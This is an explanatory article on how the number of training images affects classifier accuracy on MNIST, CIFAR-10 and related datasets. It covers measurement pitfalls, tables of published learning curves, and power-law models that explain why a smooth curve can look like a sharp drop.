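# How the number of training images affects accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

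## The benchmarks and how the effect of training-set size is measured

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from images labelled with the correct category. A training procedure adjusts the network until its answers match the labels. The number of labelled images used for training (the training-set size, or n) has a large effect on how accurately the trained network classifies other images. Researchers measure this effect by training the same kind of network on smaller and smaller portions of a standard image collection and plotting accuracy against n. This plot is called a learning curve, though many papers also use that name for a plot of accuracy against training time.

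Much of this work uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On both, accuracy falls as the training set shrinks, and over some range of sizes it falls quickly. That range might mark a threshold, a particular training-set size n at which accuracy jumps, or it might only be the steep part of a smooth curve, where halving the data lowers accuracy by the most percentage points. Telling these apart requires some care in how the effect is measured.

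### The image sets

*The MNIST Database*, the official page by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, lists 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28×28-pixel greyscale picture of one handwritten digit. The three researchers built the dataset from two collections held by NIST, the US standards agency. Census Bureau employees wrote the neater collection and high-school students the messier one. The training and test sets each contain digits from both collections, but no writer appears in both sets, so the test set measures accuracy on the handwriting of people who are not in the training set.

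CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky) lists ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Random guessing therefore scores 10% on average, the chance level. An MNIST image has 784 brightness values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

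Two other ten-class sets appear alongside MNIST and CIFAR-10. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (*Fashion-MNIST*, 2017) designed Fashion-MNIST as a harder drop-in replacement for MNIST. It has the same image format and the same 60,000/10,000 split but shows clothing. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of 32×32-pixel colour images of digits cropped from photographs of buildings, and TensorFlow distributes it with 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images. A thesis from July 2026, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics*, still tests its classifiers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

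### Training and testing a classifier

Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, use the standard formulation of the problem. A classifier f_θ has adjustable parameters, or weights, θ, and the aim is to find a θ for which f_θ(x) = y whenever x is an image and y its correct label. A loss function measures the error on each image. The usual one, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Training lowers the average loss over the training images through repeated updates called gradient steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on one batch of images. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With batches of 256, an epoch takes about 195 steps on the full CIFAR-10 training set and two on 500 images.

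Test accuracy is the share of unseen test images that the network classifies correctly, and test error is one minus that share. Accuracy on the training images is a poor guide, because a large network can memorise them. A network overfits when it fits quirks of its training images at the expense of accuracy on new ones. The risk depends on the model's capacity, meaning how complicated a function it can fit. Researchers usually vary capacity through the network's width, depth or number of parameters. Greydanus (2020), in *Scaling down Deep Learning*, describes an interpolation threshold at which the learning procedure can only just fit the whole training set.

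Most networks in subset experiments have far more weights than training images. Brigato and Iocchi's networks have between about 27,000 and 398,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, so with 100 training images even the smallest has about 270 weights per image. In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) trained a very large network on portions of ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection. As training went on, the cross-entropy on unseen images grew far worse, while the error rate mostly levelled off. Overfitting was making the network too confident in its answers more than it was changing them.

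Nearly all of these networks are convolutional. Each layer slides small filters, 3 by 3 pixels in Brigato and Iocchi's case, across the image, so one filter can detect an edge or a corner anywhere in it. Residual networks, or ResNets, have shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train. The number in a name such as ResNet-34 is the number of layers.

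### The experiment, step by step

Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of training-set size on CIFAR-10 in a typical way in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*. For their 80-image result, they drew eight training images at random from each class, trained a ResNet-34 with fresh random weights on them for 160 epochs, and scored it on all 10,000 test images. This is training from scratch, as opposed to pretraining, in which the network has already learned from other images. They did this 20 times and recorded the average accuracy and the standard deviation, then repeated the procedure for training sets that doubled in size from 10 to 1,280 images. Plots of accuracy against the number of training images, n, usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which every doubling of n takes up the same width.

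The test set stays the same size throughout, so accuracy is measured the same way at every n. The training subset has to be drawn at random, and this matters on MNIST. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced the digits back to their writers and found that, over most of the training file, every other image comes from the Census Bureau batch in its original order, where each writer's digits are grouped together. The first 500 images would therefore include about 250 digits from a handful of people.

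Brigato, Barz and colleagues report in *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) that about 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images duplicate training images, so they used a cleaned test set called ciFAIR-10. The duplicates inflate accuracy more for large training sets than for small ones. The full training set of 50,000 images contains duplicates of all 330 or so of those test images, while a training set of 500 contains duplicates of about three.

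### Why published curves are hard to compare

Training-set sizes are easy to misread because some sources count all the images and others count images per class. Arora and his co-authors give n as a total. Brigato and Iocchi give images per class, so their "sCIFAR10-1280" has 12,800 images, while the largest subset in the Arora experiments, also labelled 1280, has 1,280 (128 per class). The accuracies for these two subsets, about 71% and 49%, come from different ResNets and a tenfold difference in data. Michael Nielsen, in notes on tiny subsets of MNIST, also counts per digit, so his "10 examples" means 100 images.

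Training subsets can also be drawn in different ways. A balanced draw takes the same number of images from each class, as in the Arora protocol, while a plain random draw ignores class. At the smallest sizes, a random draw can miss some classes altogether, and the network cannot learn a class it has no example of. With 10 random images, each class has a 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, chance of being absent, so on average three or four of the ten classes are missing. The expected number of missing classes falls to 1.2 at 20 images and practically zero at 100. Bornschein and his co-authors tried both kinds of draw, saw no reliable gain from balancing, and used plain random draws, with as few as 20 images on MNIST. Above about 100 images, the choice probably matters little.

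The n on the axis may or may not include the images used to choose training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each gradient step). The sound way to choose these settings is to hold back some labelled images as a validation set. CIFAR-10 comes without one, so according to *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) each author has to take one from the training images. Bornschein and his colleagues took theirs from the subset. Their axis shows "available" images, of which 90% normally train the weights and 10% are used to choose settings and correct the network's confidence, so a point at 500 stands for 450 training images. In one of their CIFAR-10 comparisons the split is half and half. Brigato and colleagues split their 500-image subsets roughly 60/40, chose the settings, and then retrained on all 500. An experimenter who tuned on the other 49,500 images would report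 the same n while using a hundred times as many labels.

Some papers use the test set to choose which epoch's accuracy to report. Arora and colleagues report the ResNet's best test accuracy in any epoch, and Brigato and Iocchi likewise took the maximum test accuracy in each run. Because accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch, the maximum is on average too high. This bias may well vary with training-set size. In their runs without data augmentation (altered copies of the images), Brigato and Iocchi trained for 400 epochs at 100 images and for 50 epochs at 12,800, so the small subsets had eight times as many readings from which to take a maximum. If that matters, it makes accuracy on small subsets look better than it is, and accuracy appears to fall less steeply as the training set shrinks.

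The meaning of "epoch" also varies between studies. Bornschein and colleagues define it as the number of gradient steps in one pass through the full dataset, even when they train on a subset. Fifty of their epochs on a 500-image CIFAR-10 subset are therefore nearly 10,000 steps, compared with 100 under the usual definition. They also plot cross-entropy, while most others plot accuracy, so chance level in their plots is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3.

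Differences like these add up. Brigato and colleagues compared results for a widened ResNet after ordinary training on 500 CIFAR-10 images (50 per class), and the accuracies varied by almost nine points. Two earlier papers reported 46.5% and 52.2%. Brigato and colleagues reached 55.2%, on the slightly harder ciFAIR-10 test set, mostly by tuning the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small).

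### Noise between runs

Two runs with identical settings still give different accuracies. Bornschein and colleagues attribute this to which images were drawn for training, the random starting weights, and how the images were randomly grouped into batches. The draw matters a great deal with only ten training images, because if the only cat among them looks unusual, the network has no other cat to learn from.

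The Arora experiments can roughly separate these causes because they also include a kernel method, a classifier that compares images with a fixed similarity function and learns no new features. It has no random starting weights or batches, so its results vary only with the draw of training images. The table gives standard deviations over 20 repeats, in accuracy points. The last column gives the uncertainty from the limited size of the test set, calculated for the ResNet's average accuracy at each n.

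| Training images (per class) | ResNet-34 | Kernel method (14 layers) | Test-set sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1) | 1.99 | 2.43 | 0.35 |
| 40 (4) | 1.39 | 1.91 | 0.40 |
| 160 (16) | 1.38 | 1.17 | 0.45 |
| 640 (64) | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 1,280 (128) | 1.31 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

With 10 training images, the kernel method's accuracy varies at least as much as the ResNet's, so the random choice of images could explain all of the ResNet's variation. With 1,280 images, the ResNet varies about twice as much as the kernel method. If the choice of images affects both methods equally, which is a guess, then starting weights and batches would by themselves produce a variation of about 1.1 points, compared with the ResNet's total of 1.3.

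Scatter this large can create false bumps and sudden changes in the accuracy curve. The ResNet's average accuracy rose by 2.9 points between 10 and 20 images, but the standard deviation across runs was 2.0 points at 10 images and 2.5 at 20. If the scatter is normally distributed, a single run at each size would show accuracy falling nearly one time in five. Averaging over 20 runs reduces the standard error of the mean at 10 images to about 0.45 points. Brigato and Iocchi averaged over 10 runs, and Bornschein and colleagues over 30. The 2022 benchmark by Brigato and colleagues also averaged over 30 runs, but these covered only three training subsets, with ten sets of starting weights for each.

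The test set adds an error that no amount of retraining removes, since its 10,000 images are themselves a sample. Yadav and Bottou use the textbook formula. Suppose the network's true error rate is ν and treat each of m test images as an independent trial. The number of mistakes then has variance mν(1 − ν), the measured error rate has standard deviation √(ν(1 − ν)/m), and a 95% interval is about two of those either way:

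ν ± 2·√(ν(1 − ν)/m)

On a test set of 10,000 images, an error of 1%, typical of a good MNIST classifier, has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.2 percentage points, or 100 ± 20 mistakes. The interval widens to ±0.6 points at 10% error and reaches its maximum of ±1 point at 50% error. This uncertainty is usually smaller than the variation between training runs on CIFAR-10 subsets, but on full MNIST it is a fifth of the error being measured.

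Comparisons between points on one curve are more precise than this suggests, because every network is tested on the same images, and unusually hard ones lower all the scores together. The comparison depends on the images where the two classifiers disagree, with one right and the other wrong. In Yadav and Bottou's example, one classifier makes 200 mistakes and another makes 170. Forty images are misclassified only by the first and ten only by the second. The separate intervals for their error rates, 2.0% ± 0.28 and 1.7% ± 0.26, overlap, but a gap of 30 among 50 disagreements is far above the cut-off for chance, which is about 1.7·√50, or 12.

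Years of reuse have made error rates on the official MNIST test set slightly too low. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test digits that had never been released. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, had an error rate of 1.08% on these digits, compared with 0.82% on the official 10,000. The ranking of the classifiers they tested hardly changed.

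## What happens to accuracy as training images are removed

On MNIST a classifier can lose more than nine-tenths of its training images and still read 97% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10 the same cut costs 11 to 20 points, depending on how the network is trained. The tables below give the measured curves. Studies space their training-set sizes differently, so the tables also give the gain per doubling. For accuracies A₁ and A₂ at sizes n₁ and n₂, this is

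(A₂ − A₁) / log₂(n₂/n₁)

The number of accuracy points gained per doubling of the training set is also the number lost each time the set is halved. Going from 10 images to 50 is 2.32 doublings, so a rise of 27.9 points over that range is 12.0 points per doubling. The steep region is where this number is largest. Over a wide range it is only an average, and the curve may be much steeper in some parts than in others.

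### MNIST

Nielsen trained several classifiers on 1, 5 or 10 images of each digit, drawn at random from MNIST. For comparison, Nielsen also trained them on 50,000 images and held back the other 10,000 images in the training file to measure accuracy. One writer's digits can appear in both the training images and the held-back images, which cannot happen with the official test set. This overlap probably raises the measured accuracy slightly at 50,000 images and hardly affects it at 100.

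The table shows two of the classifiers, a kernel support vector machine (SVM) and a convolutional network. The SVM separates each pair of digits with the boundary that leaves the widest margin. The convolutional network resembles LeNet-5, with two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Nielsen trained it with dropout, which switches off random units at each step to reduce overfitting.

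| Training images (per class) | Kernel SVM, accuracy % | Gain per doubling | Convolutional network, accuracy % | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1) | 41.9 | – | 56.9 | – |
| 50 (5) | 69.7 | 12.0 | 76.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 (10) | 75.5 | 5.7 | 86.5 | 9.9 |
| 50,000 (about 5,000) | 97.3 | 2.4 | 99.1 | 1.4 |

Both classifiers lose about 30 percentage points of accuracy or more when the training set shrinks from 100 images to 10. The 500-fold cut from 50,000 images to 100 lowers the network's accuracy by less than 13 points. The network gains slightly more per doubling from 50 to 100 images than from 10 to 50, but that may be chance. Nielsen gives one figure per size, with no measure of spread, and describes the notes as exploratory work with little effort spent on tuning.

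The curve must also be steep below 10 images. A classifier trained on a single image can only predict one class, which is right about 10% of the time. Accuracy must therefore rise by an average of 14 points per doubling to reach 56.9% at 10 images, a faster rise than anywhere in the table.

In Nielsen's comparison, a linear SVM and a nearest-neighbour rule both match the kernel SVM's 41.85% at 10 images. This is expected, because with one image per digit all three methods amount to giving a new digit the label of the most similar training image. With 50,000 images, the linear SVM reaches 94.8% and the other two exceed 97%. Nielsen conjectured that a good enough method could pass 95% with 10 images and 99.5% with 100. None of the methods in the notes came close, although adding copies of the digits shifted by one pixel raised the network's accuracy to 92.1% at 100 images.

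Nielsen's table has nothing between 100 images and 50,000. Illarionov and Khudorozhkov (2018) covered part of that range in *Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms*. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of 100 random subsets of MNIST containing 4,200 images, or 7% of the training set. Test accuracy fell below 97% only once. Inception-v1 stayed above 97% on all 100 subsets. They also found that accuracy levels off at about 6,000 images, even for a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units, though its final accuracy is lower.

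When the two studies are combined, MNIST accuracy rises about two points per doubling from 100 to 4,200 images and about 0.6 points per doubling from 4,200 to 50,000. These figures are rough because one study used Nielsen's network and the other a ResNet. They still place the steep part of the MNIST curve at or below about 100 images, far fewer than most people train on.

In Illarionov and Khudorozhkov's results, average accuracy at 3,000 images was still about 97%, but only 41 of 100 runs with different starting weights passed 97%, compared with 99 of 100 subsets at 4,200. The count fell this sharply because it used a fixed threshold. If typical accuracy slips from just above 97% to just below it, far fewer runs pass, while the average falls by perhaps a few tenths of a point.

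### CIFAR-10 with up to 1,280 images

On CIFAR-10 the smallest training sets are close to useless. The figures below are the ResNet-34 averages from the experiment by Arora and colleagues.

| Training images (per class) | ResNet-34, accuracy % | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (1) | 14.6 | – |
| 20 (2) | 17.5 | 2.9 |
| 40 (4) | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| 80 (8) | 23.3 | 3.8 |
| 160 (16) | 28.3 | 5.0 |
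| 320 (32) | 33.2 | 4.9 |
| 640 (64) | 41.7 | 8.5 |
| 1,280 (128) | 49.1 | 7.5 |

With 10 CIFAR-10 images, the network is less than five points above chance, while Nielsen's network on MNIST was 47 points above it. The gain per doubling then grows until the training set reaches 640 images, whereas on MNIST it shrinks as the set grows. Halving a set of 1,280 images lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, and halving it again lowers accuracy by another 8.5. Each halving after that has a smaller effect, because accuracy is approaching 10%, which is chance.

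The kernel method in the same experiment improves more evenly, gaining 6.1, 6.1 and 6.2 points over the last three doublings. It is more accurate than the ResNet up to 640 images and slightly less accurate at 1,280 (48.9% against 49.1%). The ResNet's 8.5-point jump between 320 and 640 images therefore reflects its poor accuracy at 320, and other classifiers need not show the same jump. Accuracy is still rising quickly at 1,280 images, where the experiment stops, so the experiment cannot show where the steep region ends.

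### Two networks on CIFAR-10

Brigato and Iocchi extended the curve to training sets ten times smaller. They compared four networks on balanced subsets of CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, with 100 to 12,800 images. Three are plain networks with four convolutional layers that differ only in the number of filters. The largest of these, CNN-hc, starts with 32 filters and doubles the number at each layer. The fourth, a ResNet-20, has fewer weights than CNN-hc (273,000 against 398,000) but does about twice as much arithmetic per image.

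The table gives their results with data augmentation. They shifted each CIFAR-10 image by up to four pixels and mirrored it at random. For Fashion-MNIST they used smaller shifts and no mirroring, and for the street numbers in SVHN they also varied brightness and contrast. CNN-hc used dropout, switching off 70% of the units in its last layer. Each figure is the average of 10 runs, and the figures in brackets are the gains over the row above.

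| Training images (per class) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, CNN-hc | SVHN, CNN-hc | Fashion-MNIST, CNN-hc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10) | 26.6 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 73.9 |
| 200 (20) | 33.9 (+7.3) | 38.2 (+5.7) | 58.2 (+23.8) | 77.7 (+3.8) |
| 400 (40) | 38.5 (+4.6) | 45.5 (+7.3) | 76.6 (+18.4) | 81.2 (+3.5) |
| 800 (80) | 46.9 (+8.4) | 52.6 (+7.1) | 83.2 (+6.6) | 83.2 (+2.0) |
| 1,600 (160) | 60.3 (+13.4) | 60.3 (+7.7) | 87.4 (+4.2) | 86.5 (+3.3) |
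| 3,200 (320) | 71.0 (+10.7) | 67.7 (+7.4) | 89.5 (+2.1) | 88.0 (+1.5) |
| 6,400 (640) | 79.4 (+8.4) | 73.0 (+5.3) | 91.0 (+1.5) | 89.6 (+1.6) |
| 12,800 (1,280) | 84.8 (+5.4) | 77.2 (+4.2) | 92.4 (+1.4) | 90.8 (+1.2) |

Like the ResNet-34 figures above, the numbers in this table are each run's best test accuracy in any epoch, so they are all somewhat too high.

ResNet-20's accuracy rises most steeply between 800 and 3,200 images, with its largest gain, 13.4 points, between 800 and 1,600 and its next largest between 1,600 and 3,200. CNN-hc, trained on the same task with the same augmentation, has no such steep region. It gains 7.3, 7.1, 7.7 and 7.4 points at the four doublings from 200 to 3,200 images. Brigato and Iocchi's table has no standard deviations, but if their runs varied about as much as the ResNet-34 runs did, each of these gains is uncertain by around 0.6 points, and the four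 are indistinguishable. Variation of that size is much too small to explain the gap between ResNet-20's 13.4 points and CNN-hc's 7.7 at the doubling from 800 to 1,600 images.

Whether accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops sharply at about 1,000 images depends on the network. The ResNet and CNN-hc both score 60.3% at 1,600 images. The ResNet is worse than CNN-hc below that size, by about six points at 800 images. It is better above that size, by nearly eight points at 12,800, so its curve is steeper in the middle.

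The location of the cliff also depends on the training recipe. Without augmentation, the ResNet-20's accuracy rises from 23.3% at 100 images to 71.5% at 12,800. Its largest gain, 11.0 points, comes between 3,200 and 6,400 images, four times as many as with augmentation. CNN-hc without augmentation gains between 5.0 and 5.8 points at each of the seven doublings, so its accuracy rises from 31.9% to 69.8% in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no clear threshold.

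### The same network on three tasks

The last three columns of the table show the same network on different tasks. On SVHN, accuracy falls steeply when the training set is small. CNN-hc loses 18 points when the training set shrinks from 400 images to 200, and another 24 when it shrinks to 100. Above 800 images, each halving lowers accuracy by less than five points. The steep drop on SVHN depends less on the choice of network than the one on CIFAR-10 does. The augmented ResNet-20 shows almost the same pattern on SVHN, gaining 26.0, 17.2 and 8.4 points over the first three doublings.

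Other measurements suggest that the SVHN curve is flatter below 100 images than above. *Not All Instances Are Equally Valuable* (2025), a paper on dataset distillation (compressing a training set into a few artificial images), includes baseline accuracies for real images drawn at random. On SVHN these are 14.6% with 10 images, 35.1% with 100 and 70.9% with 500. Accuracy therefore rises by about 6 points per doubling between 10 and 100 images, and by about 15 between 100 and 500. The curve is S-shaped, with its steep part at a few hundred images. Papers in this field often reprint such baselines from one another, so the runs may be older than 2025.

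The matching baseline for CIFAR-10 is 14.4%, 26.0% and 43.4%. Accuracy is about equally low on the two tasks with 10 images, but differs by 27 points with 500. The gap narrows to 10.6 points with all the images, where a three-layer convolutional network scores 95.4% on SVHN and 84.8% on CIFAR-10, according to *TGDD* (2025), another distillation paper. Comparing two tasks at only one training-set size can therefore make them look alike or very different, depending on the size.

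Fashion-MNIST accuracy has no steep region between 100 and 12,800 training images. The gain per doubling falls from 3.8 points to 1.2. The only irregularity is at 800 images, where accuracy is 83.2% both with and without augmentation, although augmentation helps at every other size. That may be a copying error, and without it the gains would shrink more smoothly. The steep part of the curve must lie below 100 images, because a classifier trained on one image scores 10% and this one scores 73.9% with 100, an average gain of nearly 10 points per doubling.

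CNN-hc needs about 120 images to reach 75% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, 380 on SVHN and 8,900 on CIFAR-10, based on interpolation between the rows. All three datasets have ten classes and the network differs only in its input layer, so the 70-fold difference between Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes almost entirely from the images themselves.

### CIFAR-10 from 50 images to the full set

Brigato and Iocchi use at most about a quarter of CIFAR-10. The best curve for the whole range comes from research on coreset selection, which looks for small subsets that can stand in for a full training set. Guo, Zhao and Bai published the curve in 2022 as the baseline of randomly chosen images in a comparison called DeepCore, and *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) reprints it. Each figure is the average of five ResNet-18 networks, trained with random shifts and mirroring.

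The last column comes from an experiment in the 2025 survey itself. It used the same training recipe, but with 10% of the images given a wrong class label.

| Training images (share of the full set) | Accuracy %, correct labels | Gain per doubling | Accuracy %, 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 21.0 | – | 20.4 |
| 250 (0.5%) | 30.8 | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| 500 (1%) | 36.7 | 5.9 | 34.6 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 64.5 | 12.0 | 57.2 |
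| 5,000 (10%) | 75.7 | 11.2 | 67.8 |
| 10,000 (20%) | 87.1 | 11.4 | 79.6 |
| 20,000 (40%) | 92.1 | 5.0 | 86.9 |
| 50,000 (100%) | 95.6 | 2.6 | 90.8 |

Removing half of the CIFAR-10 training images lowers accuracy by only 2.3 points, to 93.3%. Going from 20,000 images to 10,000 lowers it by 5 points, and each further halving lowers it by about 11 points, down to 2,500 images and probably somewhat below. At 500 images, accuracy is almost 60 points lower than with the full set, and further cuts reduce it by less. The steep region for this network covers roughly 500 to 10,000 images, a wider and later range than for the ResNet-20.

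Part of that steepness probably comes from the training recipe. Every network trained for 200 epochs in batches of 128, so the networks with 500 images took about 800 gradient steps and those with the full set took about 78,000. The recipe is common, and Moser, Nauen and colleagues (2025) still followed it for the coreset experiments in *SubZeroCore*.

Wrong labels reduce accuracy most in the same steep region. They lower it by 2 points at 500 images, 7 to 8 points between 2,500 and 10,000, and just under 5 at the full set. Mislabelling an image reduces accuracy far more than deleting it. Training on a random 90% of CIFAR-10 gives 95.2%, 0.4 points below the full set. Training on all the images with the other 10% mislabelled gives 90.8%.

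All these curves use randomly chosen images. Choosing them more carefully seldom improves accuracy at 500 images. Of the eleven selection methods the survey lists at that size, only three beat random selection, which reaches 36.7%. The best, GraphCut, reaches 42.8%. Methods that do well on tiny subsets also tend to do worse than others on large ones. On MNIST, Illarionov and Khudorozhkov found that choosing 3,000 images by a criterion raised the number of runs above 97% from 41 in 100 to 72. In both cases the images are selected from the full set, so these methods don't help someone who has only 500 images.

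### Measurements from 2026

The curves so far rest mostly on work from before 2025. More recent results show higher CIFAR-10 accuracy in the steep region and about the same accuracy at the top. In *Generative Cross-Entropy*, Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network without shortcuts, from scratch on balanced subsets of 2,000 and 5,000 images. Their augmentation was much heavier than shifting and mirroring, and included blending pairs of images and pasting a patch of one image into another. Each figure is an average over five runs.

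They also tested a new loss function, GenCE, which divides the probability the network gives an image's correct class by the total probability it gives that class across the batch. Becoming more confident about a class on every image at once therefore doesn't reduce the loss.

| Training images (per class) | ResNet-50, cross-entropy | ResNet-50, GenCE | VGG-19, cross-entropy | VGG-19, GenCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
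| 2,000 (200) | 72.5 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| 5,000 (500) | 84.1 | 85.2 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Gain per doubling | 8.7 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 6.7 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, the ResNet-50 scores 84.1% at 5,000 images, where the ResNet-18 in the DeepCore baseline scored 75.7%. With 2,000 images, it scores 8 points higher than the ResNet-18 did with 2,500. The network, augmentation and batch size all differ between the two studies, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributes to the gap. Changing only the loss function adds about 4 points at 2,000 images and about 1 point or less at 5,000, so halving the training set lowers accuracy by between two and three points less than it does with cross-entropy.

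Accuracy with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has not changed as much for a network of this kind. DeepCore reported 95.6% in 2022, and *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) reports 95.27% for a ResNet-18, and 95.24% after 80% of its weights are removed. The best accuracy on MNIST has changed even less. Illarionov and Khudorozhkov cite a 2013 result of 99.79%, or 21 errors on 10,000 test images, and Nielsen points out that some misclassified digits are too ambiguous to have a true label.

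If accuracy with the full CIFAR-10 training set stays near 95% while accuracy at 5,000 images rises from 76% to 84%, then removing nine-tenths of the images lowers accuracy by about 11 points instead of about 20. The 11 is an estimate because Zhan and colleagues do not give a full-set result for their own networks.

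## Why a smooth curve can look like a cliff

The ResNet-18 in the DeepCore baseline loses about 2 points of accuracy when its CIFAR-10 training set shrinks from 50,000 images to 25,000, and 11 points when it shrinks from 5,000 to 2,500. A smooth curve with no threshold can produce both losses, even though the difference makes it look as if something breaks in between. If halving the data always multiplies the error by about the same factor, each halving takes off more points as the error grows. Power laws work this way, and researchers have fitted them to neural network learning curves since the early 1990s.

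### The three parts of a learning curve

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image classification on subsets of very different sizes. They divided the typical curve of error against training-set size into three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. With more data, error falls as a power of that size. Finally, error approaches a floor that more data cannot lower, because some images are ambiguous and some labels are wrong.

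Hestness and colleagues ran their image experiments on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using subsets of 1,000 to 800,000 images (1 to 800 per class). Below about 25,000 images (25 per class), the ResNets guessed almost at random, with an error near 99.9%. Above that size, error fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.31. The exponent was 0.49 for top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. The steepness of a curve therefore depends on the error measure as well as the task. They reached the third region, where error levels off at a floor, only on toy problems, so for real tasks it is an expectation.

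Researchers found that some networks stayed at chance accuracy even with plenty of training data. They called these failures "accuracy cliffs" and attributed them to poor optimiser settings or starting weights.

### The power law, term by term

The usual formula for the test error e at training-set size n is

e(n) = a + b·n^(−γ)

The floor a is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The scale b sets how much data the task needs: doubling b doubles the error above the floor at every n. The exponent γ says how quickly that excess error shrinks. Halving the data multiplies the excess by 2^γ, which is 1.41 for γ = 0.5 and 1.24 for ImageNet's 0.31. The cost of a halving, in error, is

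(2^γ − 1)·b·n^(−γ)

This cost grows steadily as n shrinks, and no value of n is special.

Statistical theory helps explain this form. The part of a model's squared error caused by a limited sample shrinks as 1/n, so the error itself shrinks as 1/√n, which gives γ = 0.5. Many theoretical bounds have the same form. Measured exponents are often lower, and Hestness and colleagues found values between 0.07 and 0.35 in their experiments.

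*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes another way to get the same shape. Suppose a learner masters each situation the first time it sees it, and K situations are equally common. After n random examples, the unmastered share is about e^(−n/K), an exponential curve on which most of the learning happens around n = K. If a few situations are common and a long tail of others is increasingly rare, the unmastered share falls as a power law instead, because there are always rarer cases left to see. Exponential curves also arise when a clear gap separates the classes or when someone picks the training examples deliberately. Photographs of cats and trucks drawn at random probably resemble the long-tailed case more than the uniform one.

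Two invented ten-class tasks show how much the constants matter. Both follow the law with γ = 0.5, but the hard one has e = 0.03 + 16/√n and the easy one has e = 0.005 + 0.9/√n.

| Training images (per class) | Hard task, error % | Easy task, error % |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (5,000) | 10.2 | 0.9 |
| 25,000 (2,500) | 13.1 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 (500) | 25.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 (100) | 53.6 | 3.3 |
| 500 (50) | 74.6 | 4.5 |
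| 340 (34) | 89.8 | 5.4 |
| 100 (10) | 163 (impossible) | 9.5 |

On the hard task, halving the data raises the error by 3 points at 50,000 images and by 21 points at 1,000. The error reaches chance level, 90%, near 340 images, and below that the formula no longer makes sense. On the easy task, halving the data at 1,000 images raises the error by only 1.2 points. Apart from the floor, the two curves are the same but shifted, with the easy task's error at n images matching the hard task's at 316·n, because (16/0.9)² is 316. The cliff that the hard task has at 1,000 images is therefore at about three images on the easy task, and nobody plots a curve that far down.

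### Fitting the law to CIFAR-100

Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, tested the formula carefully on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 sorted into 100 classes. They held back a fifth of the 50,000 training images for measuring error and trained on subsets of the rest:

| Training images (per class) | Networks trained | Error in predicting this size from the others, points |
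|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (25) | 16 | 2.40 |
| 5,000 (50) | 8 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 (100) | 4 | 0.54 |
| 20,000 (200) | 2 | 0.57 |
| 40,000 (400) | 1 | 0.85 |

The networks at each training-set size used non-overlapping subsets and, unless stated otherwise, were pretrained on ImageNet. To fit the curve, Hoiem and colleagues tried exponents from 0.01 to 0.99, with a mild preference for 0.5, and solved for a and b by least squares. They gave less weight to sizes where results scattered more, but did not let the number of networks at a size affect its weight.

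The last column is an average over 16 classifiers, found by leaving out one training-set size at a time and predicting the error at that size from the other four. This is a harder test than fitting all five sizes, because a curve with three free constants will pass close to almost any five points that fall smoothly. The fit's R² (the share of the variation in error that the formula accounts for) was 0.998. Fixing γ at 0.5 lowered R² to 0.988 and raised the average prediction error from 1.04 points to 1.42.

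The prediction is worst at the smallest size, and Hoiem and colleagues found that subsets below 25 images per class depart from the formula altogether. Their fit for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch shows why it has to fail. With n as the total number of images and the error in percent, it is about

e(n) = 5.7 + 1,713·n^(−0.41)

This gives an error rate of 28% at 40,000 images and 75% at 2,500. The error rate reaches 99%, the same as random guessing among 100 classes, at about 1,200 images, and an impossible 107% at 1,000.

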